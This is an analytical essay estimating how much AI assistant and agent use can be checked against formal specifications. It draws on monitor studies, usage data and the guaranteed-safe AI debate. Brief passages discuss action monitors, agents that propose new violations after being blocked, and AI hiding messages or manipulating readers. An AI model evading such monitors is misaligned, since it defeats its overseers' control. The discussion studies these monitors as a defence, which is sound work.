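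The 94 percent is for GPT-OSS-20B in retail, where the checker caught 94.1 percent of non-compliant calls. But 93.7 percent of that model's retail runs contained an identifier, such as a customer number, that the audit classed as invented or unsupported, so the checker's figure probably leaves out most of these identifiers. The checker and the audit seem to have applied different specifications, and the checker, a prompted language model, could not reliably trace where a number came from. Sah and colleagues propose a program that looks for each identifier in earlier tool results. That rule also needs careful wording, because taken literally it would reject an order number the customer typed in.

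Formal rules have done better in similar tests. Kamath and colleagues also used τ-bench, but they had a solver check each call against formal rules while the model was producing it, and the model tried again if the call broke a rule. Compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5 and from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, largely because the design blocks non-compliant calls. Task success is a more informative measure, and it also rose, from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5 and from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude.

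Yu and colleagues tested their extracted rules on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with a 26-billion-parameter open model as the agent. The figures below cover only calls that change something, such as a booking.

| Domain | Violations without rules | Violations with rules | Compliant calls without rules | Compliant calls with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) | 119 | 113 |
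| Retail | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) | 423 | 542 |

The number of compliant calls barely changed for the airline and rose for the shop, so the agent didn't become compliant just by doing less. The researchers work for the company that built the system, and they counted only violations of the clauses they had formalised. Still, this model isn't much larger than GPT-OSS-20B, so model size alone probably doesn't explain why Sah and colleagues' checker achieved so little.

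All these tests took place in simulated businesses with short lists of tools and written policies. *ActPlane* covered a more varied set of 361 office and personal tasks, each involving a request with an unsafe side effect. Rules that a program wrote from the task descriptions cut unsafe outcomes from 106 to 28. The rules also fired on 16 percent of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without them.

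### A second estimate

The share of AI use covered by at least one useful action rule needs a separate estimate. A rule is useful here if a monitor can apply it to the agent's actions, it prevents a harm that could plausibly occur in the task, and it leaves the task possible. For example, "Never send an email" isn't useful for an agent without email because it prevents no plausible harm, and a rule that blocks every action isn't useful because it makes the task impossible.

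Adding this estimate to the formalizable share would count some tasks twice, since an agent's bug fix can count towards both. A sorting function that someone requests in chat counts only towards the formalizable share, and a holiday booking only towards the share covered by rules. A conversation about whether to leave a job counts towards neither.

Nobody has measured what share of use the rules cover. Dantas and colleagues define a similar measure, the fraction of a system's safety properties that its specification language can express, and say that no study reports it consistently. But that fraction doesn't show how often the properties apply in use. Suppose a shop can formalise nine of its ten safety properties, all nine concern refunds, and refunds come up in 5 percent of conversations. Its coverage is 90 percent by their measure, but the rules cover only 5 percent of use.

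Safety rules for actions apply only when the system does more than write text, so the share of turns with tool use is a rough upper bound on the share where such rules would be useful. ChatGPT uses tools in 21.9 percent of turns and Codex in 60.3 percent, but the true share is probably well below these figures. If four fifths of the ChatGPT turns with tools involve only harmless web searches, useful rules would cover about 4 percent of all ChatGPT turns. The estimate would be much higher if "never put the user's medical details into a search query" counted as a useful rule.

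The bound also depends on whether one counts turns or conversations. If each turn had an independent 21.9 percent chance of using a tool, 63 percent of four-turn conversations would include at least one tool use. Tool use probably clusters in certain conversations, which would lower that number, but the share of conversations that a rule could cover may still exceed 21.9 percent.

### What a full guarantee would add

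An action rule constrains the agent's actions, but a full guarantee would have to cover their consequences. The payment monitor ensures that the agent never calls the payment tool for more than 200 euros without approval, but the traveller could still lose more than that without approving it. A 150-euro booking might carry a 300-euro cancellation fee, or the hotel might charge the card again for the minibar. To rule out such losses, a verifier would need a model of how prices, contracts and card payments work, which is the world model in the guaranteed-safe AI proposal.

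A guarantee about a whole task would also need a model of how the agent responds when the monitor blocks it. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a monitor. After a block, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation, so no record of their unmonitored behaviour could distinguish them. In a test of 949 runs, a cautious monitor that relied on a language model's judgement blocked 78 percent of calls, and task success fell from 25.4 to 18.0 percent. Developers therefore have to run the agent with the monitor switched on to find out how much a rule reduces task success.

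## Calculating the formalizable share

The formalizable share is a weighted average. Split all use into categories, multiply each category's usage weight by its specification rate, and add up the results:

S = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ

Here wᵢ is the usage weight of category i, meaning its fraction of all use, and pᵢ is its specification rate. The formula is exact as long as every task belongs to one category and the weights add up to 1, so all the uncertainty comes from the inputs. OpenAI and Anthropic have measured the weights, though with classifiers that make mistakes. Nobody has measured the rates, so the calculation uses the earlier judgements for technical and non-technical requests, and every result depends on them.

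### ChatGPT messages

The quickest estimate counts each category as entirely checkable or not at all. In the 2025 data from Chatterji and colleagues, programming (4.2 percent), calculation (3.0 percent) and data analysis (0.4 percent) add up to 7.6 percent of messages, a rough ceiling for the narrow share. If half of all messages ask for an output, as reported for work messages, counting only that half gives 3.8 percent. Adding translation and everything under Seeking Information to the 7.6 percent gives a generous estimate of 33.4 percent for the broad share.

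The ceiling can be too low, because programs can also check some homework answers, spreadsheets and study plans. The 3.8 percent figure is probably too low as well, because "What is 18 percent of 64?" is a request for information whose answer a program can check completely.

A more careful calculation uses a specification rate for each category. For Technical Help, the low rates give 4.2 × 25% + 3.0 × 85% + 0.4 × 30%, or about 3.7 percentage points. The table repeats this for every topic with both the low and high rates. For the broad share, the rate for programming rises from 25–45 percent to 30–55 percent, because documentation can settle some questions about code. The calculation assumes that nothing under "Other or unknown" is checkable.

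| Topic | Usage weight | Points added to the narrow share | Points added to the broad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical Guidance | 28.3% | 0.4–1.8 | 3.9–8.6 |
| Writing | 28.1% | 0.3–1.4 | 0.9–3.3 |
| Seeking Information | 21.3% | 0.4–1.0 | 10.4–15.7 |
| Technical Help | 7.6% | 3.7–5.0 | 3.9–5.4 |
| Multimedia | 5.9% | 0.1–0.5 | 0.3–1.0 |
| Self-Expression | 4.3% | 0–0.1 | 0–0.1 |
| Other or unknown | 4.5% | 0 | 0 |
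| Total | 100% | 4.9–9.8 | 19.5–34.1 |

At these rates, the narrow share of ChatGPT messages is about 5 to 10 percent and the broad share is about 20 to 34 percent. The generous shortcut gives 33.4 percent, near the top of the broad range, partly because two errors offset each other. It counts every request for information, including those no source can settle, but leaves out all the guidance that someone could check against a manual or textbook.

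Everyday calculation adds 2.6 to 2.9 points to the narrow share, more than the 1.1 to 1.9 points that programming adds. Much of the formally checkable use in consumer chat is therefore arithmetic that a calculator could already confirm. The broad share depends mostly on the specific information category, which adds 10 to 15 points.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others alone.

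| Assumption | Narrow share | Broad share |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 5–10% | 20–34% |
| Comparison with the original settles 80% of translations | 5–10% | 23–37% |
| Only half of the facts people ask for have an adequate source | 5–10% | 17–28% |
| Expressing messages contain no task and don't count | 6–11% | 22–38% |
| Programming's true share is between 2.5% and 6.2% | 5–11% | 19–35% |
| Topic mix of July 2024 | 7–12% | 18–32% |
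| Topic mix of July 2025 | 4–8% | 20–34% |

The last two rows apply each topic's average rate to the topic mix at the start and end of the year, assuming the mix within each topic stayed the same. The narrow share fell by roughly a third or more as Technical Help shrank. The broad share rose slightly because people asked for facts more often.

Newer weights from OpenAI's Signals data could change both shares. As a rule of thumb, each percentage point of use that moves from Writing to Seeking Information adds about half a point to the broad share and almost nothing to the narrow share, while each point that moves from Writing to Technical Help adds about half a point to both. Using two later figures, 7.8 percent for Multimedia and roughly 8 percent for Self-Expression, would lower the narrow share by less than half a point and the broad share by one to two points if the added use came evenly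 from the other topics.

The ranges assume that all the rates are low together or high together, because the errors aren't independent. Someone who is strict about whether a source settles a factual question will be strict about how-to advice too. If the errors were independent, many would cancel, and the broad share would probably fall between 24 and 30 percent. Since they aren't, the wider range is safer to quote.

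The narrow share is unlikely to reach 25 percent, almost regardless of the rates used. Even if programs could check every Technical Help message, they would also have to check about one in five of all other messages to reach that share. At the rates used here, they could check only 1 to 5 percent of those, and letters, recipes and health questions seem unlikely to make up the difference.

The narrow share is similar for ChatGPT use at work. In July 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues, Writing made up about 40 percent of work messages, Practical Guidance 24 percent and Technical Help just over 10 percent. If the remaining quarter is formalizable at the same rate as Seeking Information, the narrow share at work is about 6 to 11 percent. Technical Help is twice as common at work as in overall use, but most of the rest is text that someone has to read.

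### Claude conversations

Anthropic's June 2026 figures allow a rougher version of the same calculation. They give the sizes of broad groups of outputs only as fractions, so the weights are approximate. For code, the calculation uses the rate for chat requests that ask for new code or a repair. The rates for conversational and other outputs are new guesses based on similar kinds of request.

| Main output | Usage weight | Narrow rate | Broad rate |
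|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational, such as explanations and guidance | About 1/3 | 1–5% | 15–35% |
| Written, such as documents and reports | About 1/3 | 0–3% | 3–10% |
| Code and other technical work | About 1/6 | 48–75% | 48–75% |
| Other outputs, or none | About 1/6 | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Formalizable share | | 8–17% | 15–31% |

Claude's narrow share comes out at nearly twice ChatGPT's, as expected given its more technical users, but its broad share is no higher. That may be real, since people seem to look up plain facts more on ChatGPT, or it may only reflect the labels. A one-line answer to "When does the clock change?" could count as an explanation here, which would make the rate for explanations too low. The two companies' categories differ too much to support a reliable comparison of anything but the narrow share.

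### Counting tokens

If a verifier's cost grows with the amount of output it has to check, the right weight is output tokens, and agents then matter far more. With c as Codex's share of output tokens, the formula becomes:

S = c × p(Codex) + (1 − c) × p(ChatGPT)

Johnston and colleagues put c at 16.5 percent for individual users and 63.3 percent for organizational users. With illustrative rates of 60 percent for Codex and 10 percent for ChatGPT, the share is about 18 percent for individuals and 42 percent for organizations. Both rates are at the optimistic end for the narrow share. The earlier estimate for programming with agents was 36 to 58 percent, or 25 to 40 percent if none of the prompts labelled "other" can be specified. The table varies both rates and gives the result for individual users first, then organizational users.

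| ChatGPT rate | Codex rate 25% | Codex rate 40% | Codex rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% / 18% | 11% / 27% | 14% / 40% |
| 10% | 12% / 19% | 15% / 29% | 18% / 42% |
| 30% | 29% / 27% | 32% / 36% | 35% / 49% |

The bottom row is closer to a broad share. The individual figure depends mostly on the ChatGPT rate, and the organizational figure mostly on the Codex rate. Organizations have the higher share whenever Codex's rate is higher than ChatGPT's, which is true in eight of the nine cells. No cell reaches half, and with ChatGPT at 10 percent, Codex's rate would have to exceed 73 percent before most of an organization's tokens came from checkable tasks. OpenAI's own staff get 99.8 percent of their tokens from Codex, so their share nearly equals Codex's rate.

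Counting people gives much lower shares from the same rates. If everyone who used Codex in the past 28 days counts as a Codex user and everyone else as a ChatGPT user, the share is at most about 10.5 percent for individuals and about 19 percent for organizations. The share for the same companies can therefore be a fifth or two fifths depending on what is counted, so anyone quoting either figure should say which count it uses.

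The rates came from counting requests, so they should also change if we count tokens instead. Suppose that writing, fixing and restructuring code each take five times as many tokens as explaining code or managing versions. Reweighting the *SWE-chat* mix accordingly changes the estimate for agent programming from 36–58 percent to about 38–65 percent, because the explanations that no program can check get less weight. Bundling many steps into one long job lowers the estimate, because a single step that needs judgement makes all of the job's tokens count as unspecified.

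### Weighting by value

Neither messages nor tokens measure how much a task matters. To weight by value, replace each wᵢ with

nᵢ × vᵢ / Σ (nⱼ × vⱼ)

where nᵢ is the number of tasks in category i and vᵢ is the average value of one. The counts exist, but the values mostly don't. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson, based on experiments in which people chose between generative AI and money, that American users gained at least $97 billion from it in 2024 beyond what they paid. That is one total for everything people do with it, and it can't be divided between a cover letter and a bug fix.

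Wages are the usual stand-in for value. Anthropic finds that marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and that conversations about marketing managers' tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens. The mix of outputs explains about 44 percent of the relation between wages and tokens. Much of the rest is presumably because people in better-paid work develop the same kind of output further. Tokens are therefore a slightly better proxy for value than one might fear, although pharmacists' tasks remain a bad exception because conversations about them use very few tokens.

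*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) gives indirect evidence on whether weighting by wages would raise the share. It uses language models to score 17,951 O*NET tasks on how feasible it would be to train an AI to do them by reinforcement learning, meaning practice with a reward for good results. Verifiability is one of eight dimensions in the score, and one of the two on which tasks score lowest. The average score rises from 34 out of 100 in the lowest-paid tenth of jobs to 43 in the eighth tenth, then falls to 39 in the highest-paid tenth. However, any task that needs a body scores zero, which lowers the scores of many low-paid jobs for reasons unrelated to checking. Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks score highest, and none of them are well paid. Weighting by wages could therefore easily lower the share among tasks people can give to a chatbot.

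Weighting by wages also gives no value to use outside work, which made up 73 percent of ChatGPT messages in June 2025. Chatterji and colleagues argue that AI's effect outside paid work is similar in scale to its effect on paid work, and possibly larger. An employer could reasonably use a wage-weighted share, but it would be a poor measure for a regulator of consumer products.

### Weighting by stakes

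Someone who wants guarantees cares mainly about the cost of a wrong answer, so v should be the expected harm per task, which is the probability of an error times its cost. Suppose an assistant handles 990 code edits and ten medical or financial questions, and gets 5 percent of each wrong. A bad edit costs 10 euros to fix, and a wrong answer to a question costs 5,000 euros. The expected harm is 495 euros from the edits and 2,500 euros from the questions, so the questions make up 1 percent of the requests but account for 83 percent of the expected harm. If half of the edits and a tenth of the questions can be specified, the formalizable share is 50 percent by count and 17 percent by expected harm.

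No company publishes how much harm errors cause its users, and measuring it would require following people for months after a conversation. The effect on ChatGPT's share is still easy to explore, because 5.7 percent of messages concern health, fitness, beauty or self-care. The table uses the midpoint of each range of rates.

| Weight of a health message compared with any other | Narrow share | Broad share |
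|---|---|---|
| The same | 7% | 27% |
| 10 times | 5% | 24% |
| 100 times | 2% | 19% |

Both shares fall, but the broad share is still about a fifth even at the most extreme weight, because some health questions can be settled by checking a source, such as the maximum dose of a common painkiller. A weight of 100 is far too high for the whole health category, which includes skincare and gym routines. OpenAI's categories have no separate label for money, so questions about pensions can't be given their own weight.

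Stakes vary at least as much within a category as between categories. A one-line edit to the software that sets an infusion pump's dose could deserve more care than a thousand health questions, and it is also among the easiest requests to specify. Weighting by stakes lowers the formalizable share only if the high-stakes requests are mostly hard to specify. That seems likely for consumer chat, but at companies that use agents on payment systems or medical devices, the high-stakes requests may well be mostly easy to specify.

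### Studies that label prompts directly

The most reliable way to avoid assuming rates is to read real requests and record which ones have a checkable specification. No published study seems to have done this for whole requests with all five grades, but some have labelled something similar.

The closest work is *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of prompts that tend to produce factual errors. *FactBench* took 294,333 distinct English opening prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, grouped them by topic, and dropped the 48.5 percent that fitted no group. A language model then classified 45.8 percent of the remaining prompts as having answers that web searches could verify.

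That looks much higher than the estimates here. The same rates applied to the topic mix in LMSYS give a broad share of about 19 to 32 percent. The true gap is larger, because *FactBench*'s label covers requests about facts and explicitly leaves out problem solving. Without technical requests, the comparable estimate is about 11 to 21 percent.

Most of the difference probably comes from what counts as a yes. The instructions to the labelling model give "Can you write me a blog post about George Washington?" as an example of a factual request. Someone can check the dates in such a post, but no source can settle whether the post is good, so it fails the whole-request test. Travel itineraries and medical questions were the two largest groups in the finished benchmark, and many of those also need judgement. If none of the prompts that fitted no group were verifiable, the result would be 24 percent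 of all prompts. The 45.8 percent is best read as the share of common requests whose answers contain facts worth checking.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o to label 500 WildChat questions by how many valid answers each has. GPT-4o labelled 288 as having several and 89 as having infinitely many, which leaves 123 questions, or 24.6 percent, with only one. It also labelled more than three quarters of the questions as underspecified, meaning that they lack the detail needed for a concrete answer.

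The 24.6 percent falls inside the range for the broad share, but it measures something different. A request with many valid answers can still be checkable. According to the same study, mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes. A proof assistant could check any of them once somebody formalised it. Underspecified requests can also count if the user can fill in what is missing. However, the sample contains only English questions of 15 to 100 characters that end in a question mark, which excludes most requests for letters, stories and reports. The share with a single answer would presumably be lower across all messages. With 500 questions, the sampling error alone is nearly 4 points either way, and people checked the model's labels only in other parts of the study.

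*WildClaims* (2025) provides a check on the weights. Its filter classified 79.6 percent of 478,498 English WildChat conversations as neither mathematics nor coding, leaving about 20 percent as technical. Under OpenAI's categories, Technical Help makes up 15.5 percent of the same collection. The difference of about five points is large because technical requests account for most of the narrow share. *WildClaims* also samples 3,000 of the non-technical conversations and extracts factual claims from the assistant's replies. Because its labels describe answers, they don't measure the share of requests that a source would settle.

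The most promising raw material is the dataset from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025). It has a model-written list of yes-or-no requirements for each of 130,000 instructions from WildChat. By definition, an answer is acceptable only if it meets every requirement, so each list is nearly a specification. A researcher could label each requirement by whether checking it takes a program, a source or a judge, and count a request as checkable only if no requirement needs a judge. However, the lists can leave out what matters most. Models trained to satisfy them sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer.

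Ratings of job tasks could also replace the assumed rates, since both OpenAI and Anthropic match usage to O*NET tasks. Tomei and Klein Teeselink's verification score uses a scale of 1 to 10, with code that compiles at one end and contested outcomes, such as those of psychotherapy, at the other. But tasks get credit if they can be graded by rubric, which the formalizable share excludes, and a score of 7 doesn't mean that 70 percent of requests have a specification. Someone would first have to label real requests to find out what share have a specification at each score.

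### A design for measuring the share

Public conversations are enough for a decent direct measurement. The natural source is the 100,000 WildChat messages that OpenAI has labelled by topic and released. The researcher draws messages at random within each topic, includes the earlier turns of each conversation, and measures a specification rate for every topic. Weighting these rates by ChatGPT's own topic shares corrects for WildChat's different mix of topics. It doesn't correct for differences within a topic, such as harder programming questions, so a second sample from LMSYS is worthwhile. If the rate for Writing were 3 percent in one collection and 12 percent in the other, neither would be safe to apply to ChatGPT.

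Two people label each message without seeing each other's labels, the topic or the assistant's answer. Each person chooses one of the five grades or marks the message "uncertain" or "no task". Anyone who chooses a checkable grade also has to write down the condition that an answer must meet. This takes longer, but it stops people from calling a request checkable just because they feel that somebody could write a test. A third person then has to use the condition alone to tell a good answer from one with a planted fault. This step would catch a condition that wrongly accepts an empty list, for example.

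The labellers need a guide that settles common borderline cases, such as "Give me a week of dinners under 600 calories each, no nuts." One labeller will call this request test-checkable because a program can add up calories and look for nuts. Another will object that the user also wants dinners worth eating. Both readings are defensible, and the estimate could move by several points depending on which one the guide adopts, so the researcher should publish results under both.

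Messages labeled "uncertain" should stay in the total. If 7 percent of messages are clearly checkable by a program and another 6 percent are uncertain, the narrow share is between 7 and 13 percent. Dropping the uncertain messages would give a single figure of 7.4 percent and omit that range, which is the study's main finding.

Agreement between labellers must be interpreted carefully because checkable requests are rare. If two labellers each marked 7 percent of messages as checkable, they would agree on 87 percent of messages by chance, because both would mark most messages as not checkable.

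| Messages on which they agree | Cohen's kappa | Chance that one labeller's "checkable" is confirmed by the other |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.23 | 29% |
| 95% | 0.62 | 64% |
| 98% | 0.85 | 86% |

Even with agreement on 90 percent of messages, the labellers would mostly disagree about which requests are checkable. The study should report the last column alongside kappa, separately for each topic.

For a simple random sample, the number of messages needed for a margin of error e at 95 percent confidence is

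n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

A narrow share of about 7 percent, measured to within 1 point, takes about 2,500 messages. A broad share of about 27 percent, measured to within 2 points, takes about 1,900. When the sample is divided by topic, the variance of the estimate is

Var(S) = Σ wᵢ² × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ) / nᵢ

so the labellers' time should go mainly to topics that are both large and mixed. With 3,000 messages, the best division for the broad share would give Practical Guidance about a third of the sample and Seeking Information a little over a quarter, and only about 50 messages to Self-Expression, where almost nothing is checkable. The margin of error would be about 1.3 points, much smaller than the present range of 20 to 34 percent.

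At four minutes per message for each of the two labellers, 3,000 messages take 400 hours, plus the third person's time. Using a model for all the labelling would be cheaper but risky. Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite a test in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 applied one rubric about AI's effect on jobs to the same list of tasks. The models agreed on only 57 to 73 percent of the labels, and the average score ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 depending on the model. A model becomes useful once there are hand-labelled messages to measure how often it is wrong in each direction. OpenAI or Anthropic could then run it on their own logs without anyone reading them, and correct the result for the model's known errors.

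## Whether the share can grow

The formalizable share can change because people ask for different things, or because more requests of the same kind admit a checkable specification. If the usage weight of category i changes by Δwᵢ and its specification rate by Δpᵢ, the share changes by

ΔS = Σ Δwᵢ × pᵢ + Σ wᵢ × Δpᵢ + Σ Δwᵢ × Δpᵢ

where wᵢ and pᵢ are the starting values. The first sum is the effect of a different mix of requests, and the second is the effect of different rates. The third is their interaction, which matters when a category's weight and rate both change a lot.

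The example below uses real weights and invented rates. Technical Help fell from 12 to about 5 percent of ChatGPT messages between July 2024 and July 2025. Suppose its narrow rate rose from 50 to 60 percent over that year, and the rate for everything else rose from 2 to 3 percent.

| Change in percentage points | Mix | Rates | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical Help | −3.5 | +1.2 | −0.7 | −3.0 |
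| Everything else | +0.1 | +0.9 | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| All messages | −3.4 | +2.1 | −0.6 | −1.9 |

The narrow share falls from 7.8 to 5.9 percent, even though every kind of request has become easier to specify.

Raising the rates for requests for specific information would make the most difference. These requests make up 18.3 percent of messages, so raising their broad rate by ten points would add 1.8 points to the broad share. Writing is a larger category, but its narrow rates are so low that doubling all of them would add at most 1.4 points to the narrow share.

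### When coding leaves the chatbot

The share of a chatbot's requests that are checkable can fall while the share for all AI use stays the same. Suppose 85 of a chatbot's 1,000 requests are checkable: 40 of the 100 about programming and 45 of the 900 about other things. If 60 typical programming requests then move to an agent, 24 of them are checkable. The chatbot's share falls from 8.5% to about 6.5%, while the share for the chatbot and agent combined stays at 8.5%.

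| | Requests | Checkable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot before the move | 1,000 | 85 | 8.5% |
| Chatbot after the move | 940 | 61 | 6.5% |
| Agent after the move | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Both after the move | 1,000 | 85 | 8.5% |

Anyone who saw only the chatbot's logs would wrongly conclude that AI use had become harder to specify. Readers could misread the decline of Technical Help on ChatGPT in the same way.

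The total stays the same only if the unit is requests and users don't bundle them into larger jobs for the agent.

### Three meanings of "outside"

People who say that a task is outside the reach of formal specification may be making any of three claims.

| Claim | Example | Evidence that would support it | Lowers the formalizable share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has written a condition | A bug report that says only "it crashes" | Requests that come without one | No |
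| Writing one costs too much | A script to rename one folder of photos | Writing time, cost of errors, number of uses | No |
| No condition is possible | A poem that will move my wife | An argument about the task itself | Yes |

Usage data can support the first claim because logs contain what users wrote. For example, Kim and colleagues found that 5.4 percent of bug-fix requests stated the desired behaviour.

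For the second claim, logs supply only one of the inputs, the number of times a similar request comes up. A condition that costs K to write is worth writing if

n × e × L > K

where n is the number of uses, e is the chance that the check catches an error in one use, and L is the cost of that error. Yang and colleagues needed several person-weeks to specify 164 short functions. If that means four weeks of 40 hours, each function took about an hour. With an hour of expert time at 60 euros, one caught error in 20 uses, and a cost of 10 euros per error, the condition pays for itself after 120 uses. A shop's refund rules easily reach that number, while the photo script never will. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of verification to fall in this way, as developers check each new AI system against specifications that already exist.

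Logs can't support the third claim, because a labeller may fail to think of a condition that exists for a task. A single working condition refutes the claim for that task. A study in which labellers write down conditions would therefore give something close to a minimum for the share.

Since the share already counts tasks that nobody has specified yet, making specifications cheaper doesn't raise it. What rises is the part of AI use that has a written condition:

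Σ wᵢ × pᵢ × aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the fraction of specifiable tasks in category i for which somebody has written a specification. If the share is 10 percent and aᵢ rises from 5 to 50 percent in every category, the specified part grows from 0.5 to 5 percent of use, but it cannot exceed 10 percent. To raise p itself, something has to make new conditions possible. For example, a government could publish an official list where none existed, or mathematicians could formally define a concept for the first time. The rate for a category can also rise if people make more exact requests in it.

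### The case for a permanent remainder

Some users find out what they want only after seeing a response. For example, a user might ask for a funny wedding speech, read one, and realise it should be sincere. The funny speech would have met a condition written beforehand, and asking more questions at the start would have helped only if the user had already known the answers.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the person and the AI as players with the same goal. Only the person knows the goal, so the AI has to learn it by interacting with them. This suits a user who has a preference and hasn't stated it, but the wedding guest had no settled preference to discover. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that even when preferences are fixed, most kinds of data fit several different goals equally well, however much data there is.

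Another argument is that the world is too open to model. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* uses this argument against the whole guaranteed-safe AI proposal, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) answers it. In the passages Ammann quotes, Dickson tells readers not to expect proofs that a chatbot will never misinform. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but expects the earlier steps, modelling and specification, to be the hardest. Ammann also quotes Tom Dietterich's comment that safety in an open world can't be proved because a proof would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty.

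In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that even with a world model, somebody still has to show that the model matches reality, and parts of reality are unknown. One example is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans, even though biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

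These objections mostly concern guarantees about outcomes, but a task can count as formalizable without such a guarantee. For example, an answer about the boiling point of ethanol can be checked against a reference book even if no model predicts what the reader will do with the ethanol. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds therefore give little reason to lower the estimates for factual questions or code, but their arguments do limit how much safety a high formalizable share would provide.

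The effects of an answer on a person are harder still to model, and supporters of the proposal largely agree. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to interpret, and point out that such a model would itself be a form of general AI. Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, doesn't consider it promising for safe chatbots, because natural language is so open that specifying safety formally seems intractable. The proposal is also less suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do than to those that depend on large groups, whose behaviour averages out.

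This doesn't prove that the remainder is permanent. A good enough model of the wedding guest might predict that they would end up wanting a sincere speech. But people would have to trust the model's judgment of speeches, so the request would still be judgment-graded, though by a much better grader.

### Using several specifications at once

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI propose several ways around these difficulties. Two example requests help test these proposals. The first is for advice: "My mother keeps falling. Should she move into a care home?" The second is a task for an agent: "Go through my inbox, answer anything urgent and archive the rest."

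If nobody can write one adequate specification, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several, or a probability distribution over them. "Urgent" could mean that the sender asks for a reply within a day, that the sender is a client or manager, or that the message mentions a deadline this week. Suppose these meanings have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. An agent certain to satisfy the first two and fail the third has an 80 percent chance of doing what the user meant. If there is also a 25 percent chance that the right meaning isn't on the list, the figure drops to 60 percent.

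The developer could instead require the agent to satisfy every definition. The agent would then answer each message that is urgent in any of the three senses, including a sales offer that ends on Friday. Either way, nobody has checked whether the list is complete or whether the replies are good.

For the care home, the candidates might be the lowest risk of another bad fall, the most time in her own home, and the lowest cost. Moving could satisfy the first and fail the other two. The weights would now represent how much each aim matters, rather than uncertainty about what a word means, and the mother and her children may disagree about them. They couldn't tell from a score of 40 percent whether the advice was right.

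### Conservative rules

A specification can also be stricter than necessary. Ammann proposes specifying the states a system must never enter separately from its performance, so that the system has to reach a goal while avoiding those states. For the inbox, the forbidden states are easy to define: a message has been permanently deleted, or a reply has been sent without approval. But the goal, "urgent messages answered well", is as vague as the original request.

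Ammann's reply adds that a verifier can allow an untrusted system to act as long as a simpler backup system could still restore safety. In the inbox, the agent may archive messages freely because archiving is reversible, but it saves its replies as drafts because sending is not. The user then reads each draft to check what no program can.

The world model can be conservative too, meaning that it may be vague as long as it covers everything that could happen. Formal-methods researchers call this a sound overapproximation. Dickson argues that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating the entire body. Ammann replies that one can rule out infection by checking that none of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds dismisses the claim that such models can be both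 sound and informative.

In the care home case, a conservative verifier gives a useless answer. Suppose the risk of serious harm within a year can only be narrowed to 10 to 60 percent if the mother stays at home and 5 to 50 percent if she moves. A verifier with a 20 percent limit would judge both options by their worst case and reject them, even though the mother has to live somewhere. An assistant could satisfy the rule by giving no advice, but the family would still have to decide.

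Another commenter asked Ammann how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. One partial defence in the reply is to prove that an AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it cannot hide a message or manipulate the reader. This works for "What is 17 times 23?" but not for advice, which has many acceptable wordings. The same commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used AI only for tasks with a provably unique answer. That fraction would be smaller than the narrow share of the same work, because many checkable tasks have more than one correct answer.

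### Splitting the task

Engineers often verify a large system by proving something about each part and then combining the proofs. The inbox task has at least four parts: find the unread messages, decide which are urgent, answer those, and archive the others. A program can fully check the search for unread messages and, once each message is labeled urgent or not, the archiving. Checking the urgency labels and the replies still requires a judge.

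*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes letting a language model do the splitting. The language model proposes specifications and subtasks, then writes a small formal program that describes the environment. A verifier looks for cases where the program violates the specification, and the language model revises its work. In the paper's example, a delivery robot in a warehouse finds a corridor blocked, so the language model updates the specification and the program, and the robot takes another route. The paper is a research proposal and reports no experiment. Its example also has a clear aim, which is to deliver the package without a collision. In the inbox case, the verifier would check the program against the language model's own definition of "urgent", which the user might never have agreed to.

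Several parts of the care home question can be checked. The family can look up fees, waiting times and state support. If the mother has 90,000 euros in savings, the home costs 4,500 euros a month and her pension covers 1,500 of that, a program can confirm that the money lasts 30 months. These checks could prevent an expensive mistake, but they don't show whether the mother would be lonely there or whether her daughter could keep caring for her at home.

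Splitting doesn't raise the formalizable share, because the share counts whole requests.

Dalrymple and colleagues also describe the reverse case, where the whole is easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can formally define what it means for a self-driving car to recognise a pedestrian correctly, but engineers can specify that the car must not hit one. Assistants seem to have the opposite problem more often, since their arithmetic and look-ups can be checked but the purpose these serve can't.

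### AI help with writing specifications

AI could suggest specifications, criticise them, and find cases where two of them disagree. For the inbox, it might ask the user whether each of three messages is urgent: a plumber asking for a time tomorrow, a newsletter marked "last chance", and a sister's "call me when you can". Each answer rules out some definitions of "urgent". If every yes-or-no question eliminates half of the remaining definitions, six questions are enough to choose among 64. The user's definition would then be checkable, though someone would still have to read the reply to the sister to judge whether it was good.

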